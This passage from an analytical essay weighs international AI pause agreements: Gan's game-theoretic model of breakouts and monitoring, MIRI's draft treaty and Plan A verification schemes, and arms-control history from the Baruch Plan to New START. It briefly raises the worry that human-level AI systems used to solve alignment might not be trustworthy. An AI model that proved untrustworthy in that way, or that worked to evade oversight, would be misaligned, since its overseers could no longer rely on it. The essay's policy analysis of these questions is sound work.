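The lag of six months and the catch-up time of 12 months are forecasters' judgments from *AI 2027*, and 81 per cent is the share that makes them consistent. Gan did not measure any of these figures. In the simpler version, a lag of four months would imply a share of 94 per cent, and a lag of eight months would imply 58 per cent. A laggard that made all its progress alone would catch up in six months, so the leader would gain no extra time.

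In the model, the risk of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 29 per cent, and a joint pause of the same length lowers it to 27 per cent. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer without the leader losing its lead. A 24-month joint pause lowers the risk to 7 per cent, and a 36-month joint pause lowers it to about 2 per cent. However, these figures rest on the strong assumption that the first country to finish somehow ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country also finishes developing its AI, the risk after a 24-month joint pause is still 79 per cent.

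Some rules that make the leader safer also make the world more dangerous. One rule in the model slows the leader's development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. It cuts the leader's risk from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the world's from 80 to 97 per cent. The slowdown comes late, when AI models are most dangerous, and it gives the laggard time to catch up having done less safety research.

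### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

In a joint pause, both countries stop making their models more capable but continue their safety research, so the capability gap between them stays the same. Chip factories keep running, and Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The later the trailing country breaks the pause, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to reach the level where the leader stopped. It would need 12 months if it broke the pause at the start, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

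Monitoring has to deter a breakout, but its burden on each country can't exceed what that country gains from the pause. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, pausing is worth 2.5, and a breakout is worth 3.2 if it succeeds or 1 if the rival discovers it in time and starts racing again. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 per cent. If the rival has a window of w months to discover a breakout, and inspectors would discover it at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they do so in time is 1 − e^(−mw). To deter cheating, m must be at least 0.383/w, so halving the window doubles the required rate of discovery.

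A joint pause gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than a race does. Gan assumes that monitoring the pause reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the monitoring rate. Neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5, so m can't be higher than 0.056. At that rate, inspectors can deter a breakout only if the breakout window is at least 6.9 months long. The window becomes shorter than this 18.9 months into the pause.

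| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Required discovery rate (m) | Value of pausing after the monitoring bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspectors. The date changes a lot under other assumptions.

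| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The laggard matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring at half the cost | 31.8 |
| Monitoring at twice the cost | Never begins |
| A country needs two months to restart its work | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 60 per cent of control, not 50 | 2.9 |
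| The laggard has as much compute as the leader | Never begins |

Matched safety research helps sustain the pause by making it safer and so more valuable to both sides. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds for almost all of the planned 36 months. After month 31.8, a breakout could no longer succeed before the scheduled restart.

Gan writes that no evidence guides the values for survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented, so these dates are not forecasts. The general result, that the response window shrinks while compute grows during a pause, is more reliable. It holds even if nobody cheats and the gap in capability appears unchanged.

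The example also sets a low standard for success, because inspectors would discover only 32 per cent of breakouts in time. The agreement relies on neither country wanting to risk being caught. Raising the detection rate to 90 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing.

A country must also be willing to race again when it discovers a breakout. If a race carries the 80 per cent risk from the model's simulation, the leader would rather stay paused than join in. The laggard knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. The leader's threat to race becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A government that wants a pause because it fears a race may therefore be unwilling to punish cheating by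 racing, and would then need another response, such as sanctions.

How much a breakout would achieve is also debatable. In the simulation, a laggard that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but it then has nobody ahead to learn from, and the leader still finishes first. The breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

Chip controls can lengthen the response window. Slowing the laggard's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months to the window at the start. Limiting new chips on both sides would do more, because the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing.

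A short pause avoids most of these problems. A laggard six months behind needs a year to overtake the leader, so it could not get ahead by breaking out of a joint pause that lasts a year or less. By this measure, the six months of tests in the opening case would be fairly safe for the American company, even with poor monitoring.

### What would inspectors check?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement for a much longer halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, but people could continue to use existing AI. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superintelligence to be fatal if anyone builds it soon.

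The draft limits the number of calculations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may also train existing models further, up to 10²³ FLOP.

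Each country would have 120 days to declare every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and to house it at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so the owner of an undeclared cluster just under the limit could do little harm with it. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is practical because TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to make them.

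Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still need to find out what the chips are being used for. At each declared site, they would use cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare their workloads, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check the results. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could limit a site to permitted work. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

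According to Scher and colleagues' *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Remote checks built into the chips would be less intrusive, but they think secure versions are two to five years away. Satellites can monitor data centres without the host country's permission, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as one method among several.

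The draft allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. But each inspection requires a unanimous vote of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. I think this is the draft's most serious flaw. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would still have spies, but suspicion may not be enough to justify ending a treaty.

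The second detailed proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and continue towards superintelligence in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains that all chips go to "whitesites", data centres that both countries audit. Until the pause, AI keeps improving within a capability limit that the two governments raise together.

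Both proposals depend on counting chips, but Plan A lets the number of chips grow very quickly. It aims instead to slow the discovery of better algorithms, because a secret project can copy an idea but not a data centre. Tom Davidson, another forecaster, objects that this creates "dry tinder", a huge stock of compute that governments could use to race if the deal collapsed. Gan's shrinking window is a version of the same problem. MIRI's draft would let the council cap the production of new chips, which might remedy this.

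### Finding half a million chips

In one branch of Plan A, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents from the inspectors. The world has about 200 million by then, so the inspectors have missed about one in 400.

That would have been a large project by 2025 standards, but it has far less compute than the race would have used. About half of the 200 million chips are used for AI research, so the secret project has a two-hundredth of the legal research compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the project moves about a fourteenth as fast. The scenario's deal takes full effect about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence. At a fourteenth of the speed, that year of work would take 14 years. This is close to the scenario's own timeline, in which the project would succeed in about 2044.

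The margin depends on how many chips China diverts. Plan A estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, or 200,000 to 2.8 million chips, without giving the United States clear proof. At one point its median estimate was 1.5 million. By the square-root rule, a project of that size would need only about eight years and would finish before 2040. Plan A is more optimistic, and according to Astral Codex Ten, it calculates that a project with even 1.5 per cent of the world's chips would take more than a decade. It also expects inspectors to have better tools by then, including reliable lie detectors, which do not yet exist.

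Smugglers have already moved more chips than this into China, by Epoch AI's median estimate. But they had to evade only American export controls, whereas under Plan A both governments would audit the factories and trace older chips through sales records.

A hidden project must also house its chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Half a million chips would fill 50 sites of 10,000 or 500 sites of 1,000. To stay within the draft's limit of 16, the project would need more than 31,000 separate sites and would lose most of the advantage of having so many chips. A state could probably hide 500 small sites from satellites, but it would find it much harder to stop everyone who worked there from talking.

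A secret project of this kind gives the other side years to respond, while the laggard in Gan's model leaves it only months because it cheats with its whole national programme. If inspectors are at every declared data centre, a country can do that only by deceiving them or throwing them out, and its rival would learn of an expulsion the same day. Good verification therefore leaves a cheat with a poor choice between a fast breakout that everybody sees and a secret one that is very slow.

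### Progress on a few chips

Limits on chips would gradually weaken if researchers kept finding better algorithms. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued through a five-year halt, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, and 16 chips would do the work of almost 4,000.

Much of this research needs little equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every group of chips that small.

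The MIRI draft bans research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as training methods that would help cheats avoid detection. Scher lists 28 ways to check such a ban, including paid whistleblowers, interviews, and AI programs that screen a company's code. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, which is a manageable number to watch. Many ideas that work on a few chips fail in large models, so researchers must test them on more chips, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

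Banning the research might slow progress more than inspections would. Scher guesses that once the research is a crime, effort will fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress fell in proportion, five years at 10 per cent would bring only half a year's normal gains, and 16 chips could then do what took about 28 at the start of the ban. But progress is uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The estimate also covers only human researchers, and AI systems are taking over more of the research. A secret team could copy such systems freely, so inspectors would have to watch what permitted models were working on as well as what people were training.

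Plan A instead makes research public, so that neither side can hide a discovery. A critic replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks this is a mistake, because open publication is how AI advanced so fast. The critic would let only vetted researchers share advanced work, with Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A defender of the plan asked what would happen if such a laboratory discovered how to build superintelligence on a few chips. Both governments would know the method, and either could use it in secret. Inspections could then do little, and restraint would depend on both governments being too afraid to try. A ban on the most dangerous research looks better to me than full publication, but neither proposal deals well with the possibility that superintelligence could be built on a few chips.

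### Military secrets and the terms for China

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have large data centres that they will not want foreign inspectors to enter. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats this conflict between transparency and security as one of the main difficulties. Coe and Vaynman, whose theory comes in the next section, think it explains why arms control is rare. The monitoring cost in Gan's model does not account for this conflict, so the true cost of inspection is probably higher.

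MIRI's draft would use more automatic checks and fewer visits at sensitive sites. Inspectors can learn something from a building's power use and network traffic without reading any files. But a state that meant to cheat would call its secret project a military site, where inspectors would have the least access. The two governments could limit this danger by capping the number of chips at such sites, since inspectors could check the cap by counting, without learning what the chips are used for.

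China may also object to foreign inspectors anywhere on its territory. In Astral Codex Ten's account, however, China has the most to gain from the deal, because it shares many of the American worries, it is losing the race, and a joint ceiling would amount to an enforced tie. Chinese inspectors would also have the same access to American data centres. I find this account of China's interests plausible, but a government can refuse inspections even when a deal would benefit it.

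An enforced tie is harder to win support for in Washington. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement gives up the American lead. A pause that kept China several months behind would suit the United States better, but China would gain less from it and have more reason to cheat. In Gan's example, cooperation lasts 10.8 months instead of 18.9 if the leader expects 55 per cent of control in a race, and 25.7 months if it expects only 45 per cent. Letting China catch up creates a different danger, because once the two are level, either side moves ahead as soon as it breaks the agreement. In the same example, no agreement is possible if a six-month lead would be decisive, and cooperation lasts 12.4 months if a 12-month lead is needed.

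### Countries outside the agreement

A pause by the United States and China doesn't bind other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. But other countries depend on chips that coalition members would control. The draft forbids selling AI chips to outsiders without permission but presumes approval for sales to members, so joining is the easiest way to get the chips. Plan A offers other countries data centres on their own territory, access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

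Taiwan would need special treatment because it makes most of the chips and China does not recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying the arrangement that lets international inspectors visit Taiwanese nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty.

If trade restrictions and sanctions fail, the draft agreement allows its members to sabotage or bomb a project that aims at superintelligence, whether or not the host country has signed, and forbids other members to retaliate. This threat might be credible against a small country with one large data centre, but against a nuclear power it has most of the weaknesses of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that has promised not to treat an air strike as a provocation is also unlikely to keep that promise after being bombed.

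### How does a pause end?

Finke examined nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty itself. Most only have rules for a member that wants to leave. An AI pause needs criteria for when it should end, because it also delays medicines and economic growth, and a government will want to know those criteria before signing.

The simplest rule for ending a pause is a fixed date. Everyone can tell when the date has arrived, but the danger may not have passed by then. Developers who expected the pause to expire would also spend its last months preparing to race as soon as it ended. Conditions based on safety would follow the danger more closely but would be much easier to dispute. Finke recommends combining the two, with a pause of fixed length during which a new organisation works out the conditions for resuming development.

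The MIRI draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the limits once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and broadly agree on methods that would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build it. Plan A places more weight on the dangers of a very long pause. Astral Codex Ten explains that the deal could collapse for political reasons, hidden chips could eventually produce dangerous AI, and better technology could put dangerous training within reach of a university. Plan A therefore aims to end the pause within a decade or two, using closely guarded AI of human-expert ability to solve alignment in the meantime. Scher and colleagues call this type of plan an irresponsible gamble, because those systems might be unable to solve the problem or might not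 be trustworthy enough to try.

The proposals also differ on how a member may leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the member must give up or disable its large chip clusters, but a state leaving in order to race is unlikely to do so. Finke prefers four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider started to catch up. Four months is probably enough, because a notice period constrains only a country that leaves honestly, and its rival mainly needs the time to restart its own work.

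Mutual restraint is hardest to sustain if the two governments come to disagree about the danger. Suppose in 2035 the Americans are convinced they can build superintelligence safely and the Chinese are not. Under MIRI's draft, both must agree before the limits are lifted, so both would have to keep waiting. But the Americans would see little risk in advancing alone, so for them the trust dilemma would have become a prisoner's dilemma.

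## What does the record of arms control show?

Rivals have often negotiated over dangerous weapons while one of them was behind. Sometimes the laggard accepted limits, sometimes it refused them, and sometimes it signed and then cheated. The cases below show the most about whether a laggard will accept limits.

| Case | Who was ahead | What the laggard had to accept | How each side checked | How it ended |
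|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Britain and the United States | A Japanese battle fleet 60 per cent as large as America's | Spies and newspapers | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | United States | International control of its nuclear work before America gave up its bombs | Inspectors and international ownership | The Soviet Union refused |
| Agreements on missiles and missile defence, 1972 | United States, by a shrinking margin | Limits close to parity | Satellites | America left the missile defence treaty in 2002 |
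| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unclear | A total ban | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Soviet Union, in number of missiles | The end of a whole class of missiles | Inspectors on site until 2001 | America left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations that June. An international authority would own or manage all nuclear work with military uses and inspect or license the rest. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which no member of the Security Council could veto.

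The order of the steps favoured the Americans. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would reveal nothing comparable at that stage. The United States could keep making bombs until the end of the process, when it would hand them over. If it abandoned the process halfway, it would still have its arsenal and know where the Soviet uranium was. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium reserves and the state of its research, and that the plan required it to show both at the start.

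The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first, requiring every country to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect and to punish its own violators. Historians doubt that Moscow expected anyone to accept this. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, just over four years after the first American test. *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a forum post from 2026, covers the history up to 1957, when governments set up the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency.

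Fairer terms might not have saved the plan. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that there were more than enough reasons for the talks to fail. One was American overconfidence. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. But General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would last until 1956. A country that expects to stay ahead for a decade sees little need to offer its rival a fair deal, and by the time it learns that its lead is shorter than it thought, it has less to bargain with.

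An AI agreement could avoid the problem of who goes first. MIRI's draft treaty gives both countries the same 120 days to declare their chips, so neither has to reveal its position while the other waits. Experts advising the State Department in 1946 had a similar aim when they proposed spreading an international authority's reactors among several countries, so that no country would gain much if the agreement collapsed. Baruch's version of the plan gave that authority a smaller role.

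Baruch also spent much of his effort on the veto, which critics at the time considered irrelevant. If a country broke the treaty, the others could impose sanctions or go to war whatever the Security Council decided. A veto over inspections, like the one in MIRI's draft, is more serious because it can keep the other side from discovering a violation.

### Why Japan accepted a smaller navy

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. It settled for 60 per cent, or 315,000 tons against 525,000. The difference mattered because Japanese planners thought an attacking fleet crossing the Pacific had to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. A 70 per cent ratio would have kept the American fleet below that threshold, at 1.43 times Japan's strength, but the 60 per cent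 ratio put it above, at 1.67 times.

Japan accepted because a race looked worse. Its navy already took nearly a third of the national budget, and American shipyards could have outbuilt it. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, so an American fleet would have had to fight far from a well-defended base. Japan gave up equality in numbers but gained some security in its own waters. It might have got slightly better terms if American codebreakers had not been reading Tokyo's instructions to its delegates, from which the American side learned how far Japan would go.

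The treaty had no inspectors. Capital ships took years to build and usually stood in the open, so spies and press reports could reveal any large violation in time (Coe and Vaynman, 2019, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*). The British Admiralty thought inspecting ship numbers was "clearly unnecessary".

Many Japanese officers considered the ratio humiliating, and their influence grew as the government became more militarist. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The notice period at least gave the other powers time to prepare. Finke suggests four months' notice for an AI agreement, which would be shorter than the notice period in about 70 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

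A country that is behind may therefore accept second place if racing would leave it further behind and the agreement protects what it cares about most. China's position in compute is rather like Japan's in shipbuilding. But the Japanese case also suggests that later governments can come to hate such a deal even if the government that signed it had good reasons.

### Near parity in 1972

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze their strategic missiles and bombers. The United States had about four times as many intercontinental missiles, so a freeze would have kept the Soviet Union far behind, and Moscow refused. In 1972 the two countries signed two agreements. One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, at about 2,350 for the Soviet Union and 1,710 for the United States, which still had more warheads and bombers. The other, the Anti-Ballistic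 Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each country to two missile-defence sites.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the change mainly to satellites, which had become good enough to count missile silos without anyone's permission. But the Soviet Union had also caught up, and a freeze it would once have considered a defeat now preserved rough parity. The two explanations are hard to separate because both changes happened in the same eight years. Zaidi and Dafoe list parity among the unlikely conditions that might have made a deal possible in 1946.

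Parity in AI may help negotiators, but it also makes cheating harder to deter. In Gan's model, a laggard that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This was less of a problem with nuclear parity, because each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first, so a hundred extra missiles gave little advantage.

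Neither side signed purely for safety. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and argues that President Nixon's administration combined them in the ABM Treaty. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The country that is behind may therefore be right to suspect that a proposal serves the leading country's interests, and still be wise to sign it. The United States and China might find a similar shared interest in keeping dangerous AI away from others.

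The United States, the leading power, ended the ABM Treaty by withdrawing in 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted to build missile defences. A Chinese government that studied this record would have reason to ask how long the United States would stay in an agreement it signed.

### With and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing or possessing biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already ended its own weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed, then built a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Some Soviet officials later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

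In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and local doctors had to treat patients without knowing what had happened. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992. A project kept secret from inspectors must also be kept secret from people who could make it safer, so a state that secretly broke an AI agreement would have trouble asking foreign researchers about a fault in its model.

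By contrast, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so the treaty needed inspectors.

American negotiators at first demanded inspections of any missile-related site at any time. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials realised that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets in American factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, for example, the Americans used a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders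 decided that their generals opposed inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty held while inspectors were at work, but their mandate ended in 2001. American officials later said that Russia had begun testing a banned missile in 2008. They accused Russia publicly in 2014, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. China was never a party and had built many missiles of the kind it banned, which gave Washington another reason to leave.

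A paper from NIPP (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on a rival's violations because it wants to preserve the agreement. The six years between the first suspect test and the public accusation give this some support. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that states opposed to the existing international order won't accept meaningful limits at all. The INF Treaty seems to count against this, since the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. He could answer that the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev no longer wanted to overturn much of that order. But his argument would then be little help in predicting whether a government will keep a treaty, because one would first have to know what that government wants.

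### Why is arms control so rare?

Arms races waste money that both sides could save by agreeing to stop. Coe and Vaynman think states fail to agree because inspectors who search a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman point out that a state could remove this fear by allowing inspections.

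Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

A simplified version of their model shows how the two can conflict. Suppose that a state gains 3 units by cheating if nobody notices and loses 6 if somebody does. It will comply if monitoring catches at least a third of cheats. Suppose also that monitoring good enough to catch a share t of cheats reveals military secrets worth 10t units to the other side, which will attack or start arming if the secrets are worth more than 5. Monitoring can then catch at most half of cheats without provoking that response, so any level between a third and a half will support an agreement. If the secrets are worth 20t instead, the upper limit falls to a quarter, which is less than the third needed for compliance, so no level of monitoring will support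 an agreement.

| | Least monitoring that deters cheating | Most monitoring the inspected state can safely allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites already catch 40 per cent | 33 per cent | No inspectors needed | Agreement |
| Inspections reveal few other secrets | 33 per cent | 50 per cent | Agreement |
| Inspections reveal many other secrets | 33 per cent | 25 per cent | No agreement |

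The naval treaties and the 1972 agreements resemble the first row, and the INF Treaty resembles the second once negotiators had narrowed the inspections. Attempts to limit armies and air forces between the world wars resemble the third. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, so inspectors would have had to look almost everywhere. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had.

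The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the example, even if cheating were worth 30 units instead of 3, an agreement would be possible, but inspectors would have to catch 83 per cent of cheats. This seems too optimistic for AI, because in the model a country whose rival cheats is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement. A leading country that paused its AI research for a year while its rival cheated would have lost that year.

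Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest case of a weak state that refused openness even though it had little left to hide. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and at the office that guarded Saddam Hussein. He had reason to fear inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

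A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks. If 95 per cent of cheating states and 80 per cent of honest ones would refuse an intrusive inspection, a refusal should raise the estimated probability that a state is cheating from 50 per cent to only 54 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Their theory fits these cases well, but it depends on how risky officials thought inspection was. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can always say that inspectors would learn too much.

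### What could an inspector learn in a data centre?

Applied to AI, the theory suggests asking what each check would reveal besides compliance.

| What inspectors examine | What it helps to prove | What else they might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | How much compute a country has | Where to attack, and how weak a laggard is |
| Power use and network traffic | Whether a large training run is likely | The timing and scale of secret projects |
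| Training code and data | Which methods a developer is using | The developer's best ideas |
| Model weights | What the model can do | Everything, if they can copy the file |

Counting chips is most like counting battleships, because the buildings that house them are large and the number inside reveals little about how to build a better model. Inspecting code is more like inspecting the inside of a missile factory, except that an inspector can remember a good idea and use it at home without building anything. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone, so an inspector could carry out a copy in a pocket. INF inspectors in Russia could not have done that with a missile.

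The two countries would fear different things from inspections. The United States, as the leader, would mostly risk losing knowledge, because Chinese inspectors who saw its training methods could help their own developers catch up. China might worry more about exposing its shortage of chips, or about showing American planners which buildings to hit. The threat of sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy* makes this worse, since a state is unlikely to admit inspectors from a rival that openly plans to attack its data centres.

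Inspectors could wait to see a developer's records until the secrets in them had lost much of their value. A training method that gives a developer a six-month advantage, for example, is worth much less a year later. But an inspection that comes a year late can't stop a breakout that takes six months. Delayed inspections work best as a second check on evidence gathered at the time from cameras and chip counts.

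Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could report whether a state had complied and nothing more. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and Iraq's experience gives China a reason not to. Devices like the INF sensor seem more promising. An AI version would confirm that a group of chips was doing permitted work without revealing the work, and some of the verification methods in the last section are meant to do this. Engineers on both sides would need to be sure that the device did nothing else.

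### The hotline

Some measures avoid the problem because they reveal almost nothing. One is the direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev had taken nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow required very little trust. Each side encoded its messages with random keys that it printed on tape and delivered through its embassy in the other's capital, so neither had to reveal the ciphers it used elsewhere. Neither gave up weapons or admitted inspectors. The leaders first used the line in a crisis during the 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, when they reassured each other about the movements of their fleets.

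The hotline had no agreed list of events that required a call, so the AI incident channel of September 2026 could be useful before officials agree on when it must be used. But it can only help if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

### China and the end of New START

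China's position on nuclear talks is the most direct evidence of how it approaches arms control when it is behind. It has perhaps 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States each have six or seven times as many in their military stockpiles. Beijing has long held that the two largest nuclear powers should make deep cuts first. In August 2025 a foreign ministry spokesman called the idea of China joining their disarmament talks "neither reasonable nor realistic".

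China's position resembles the Soviet answer of 1964. A freeze would lock in China's inferiority, and inspections would show an enemy where to find its smaller force. An equal ceiling would suit China better but would worry the United States. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If all three countries had that limit, China and Russia, which cooperate closely, could together deploy 3,100 warheads against the United States' 1,550.

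New START's term ended on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump did not respond, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues*. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and cited a source who saw no dialogue under way. By late September, the Kremlin's spokesman was complaining that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

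Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). In their joint statement, they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no limit on anyone's arsenal (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). William Yang of the International Crisis Group said China had avoided committing to a three-way negotiation it considers unfair (Cole, *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin's Summit*, 2026).

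No treaty now limits American or Russian nuclear forces, partly because the United States insisted on including China, which has refused to join. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the United States and China waited for every other country to join.

China may be more flexible about AI than about nuclear weapons, because its best models trail by only months, while its nuclear arsenal is a fraction of its rivals'. Its willingness to accept a limit would probably depend heavily on the form of that limit. A freeze on each country's compute at present levels would lock in a large American advantage, much as a nuclear freeze would. A common ceiling on model capabilities would instead give China the enforced tie discussed in the last section.

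### Does the nuclear analogy fit AI?

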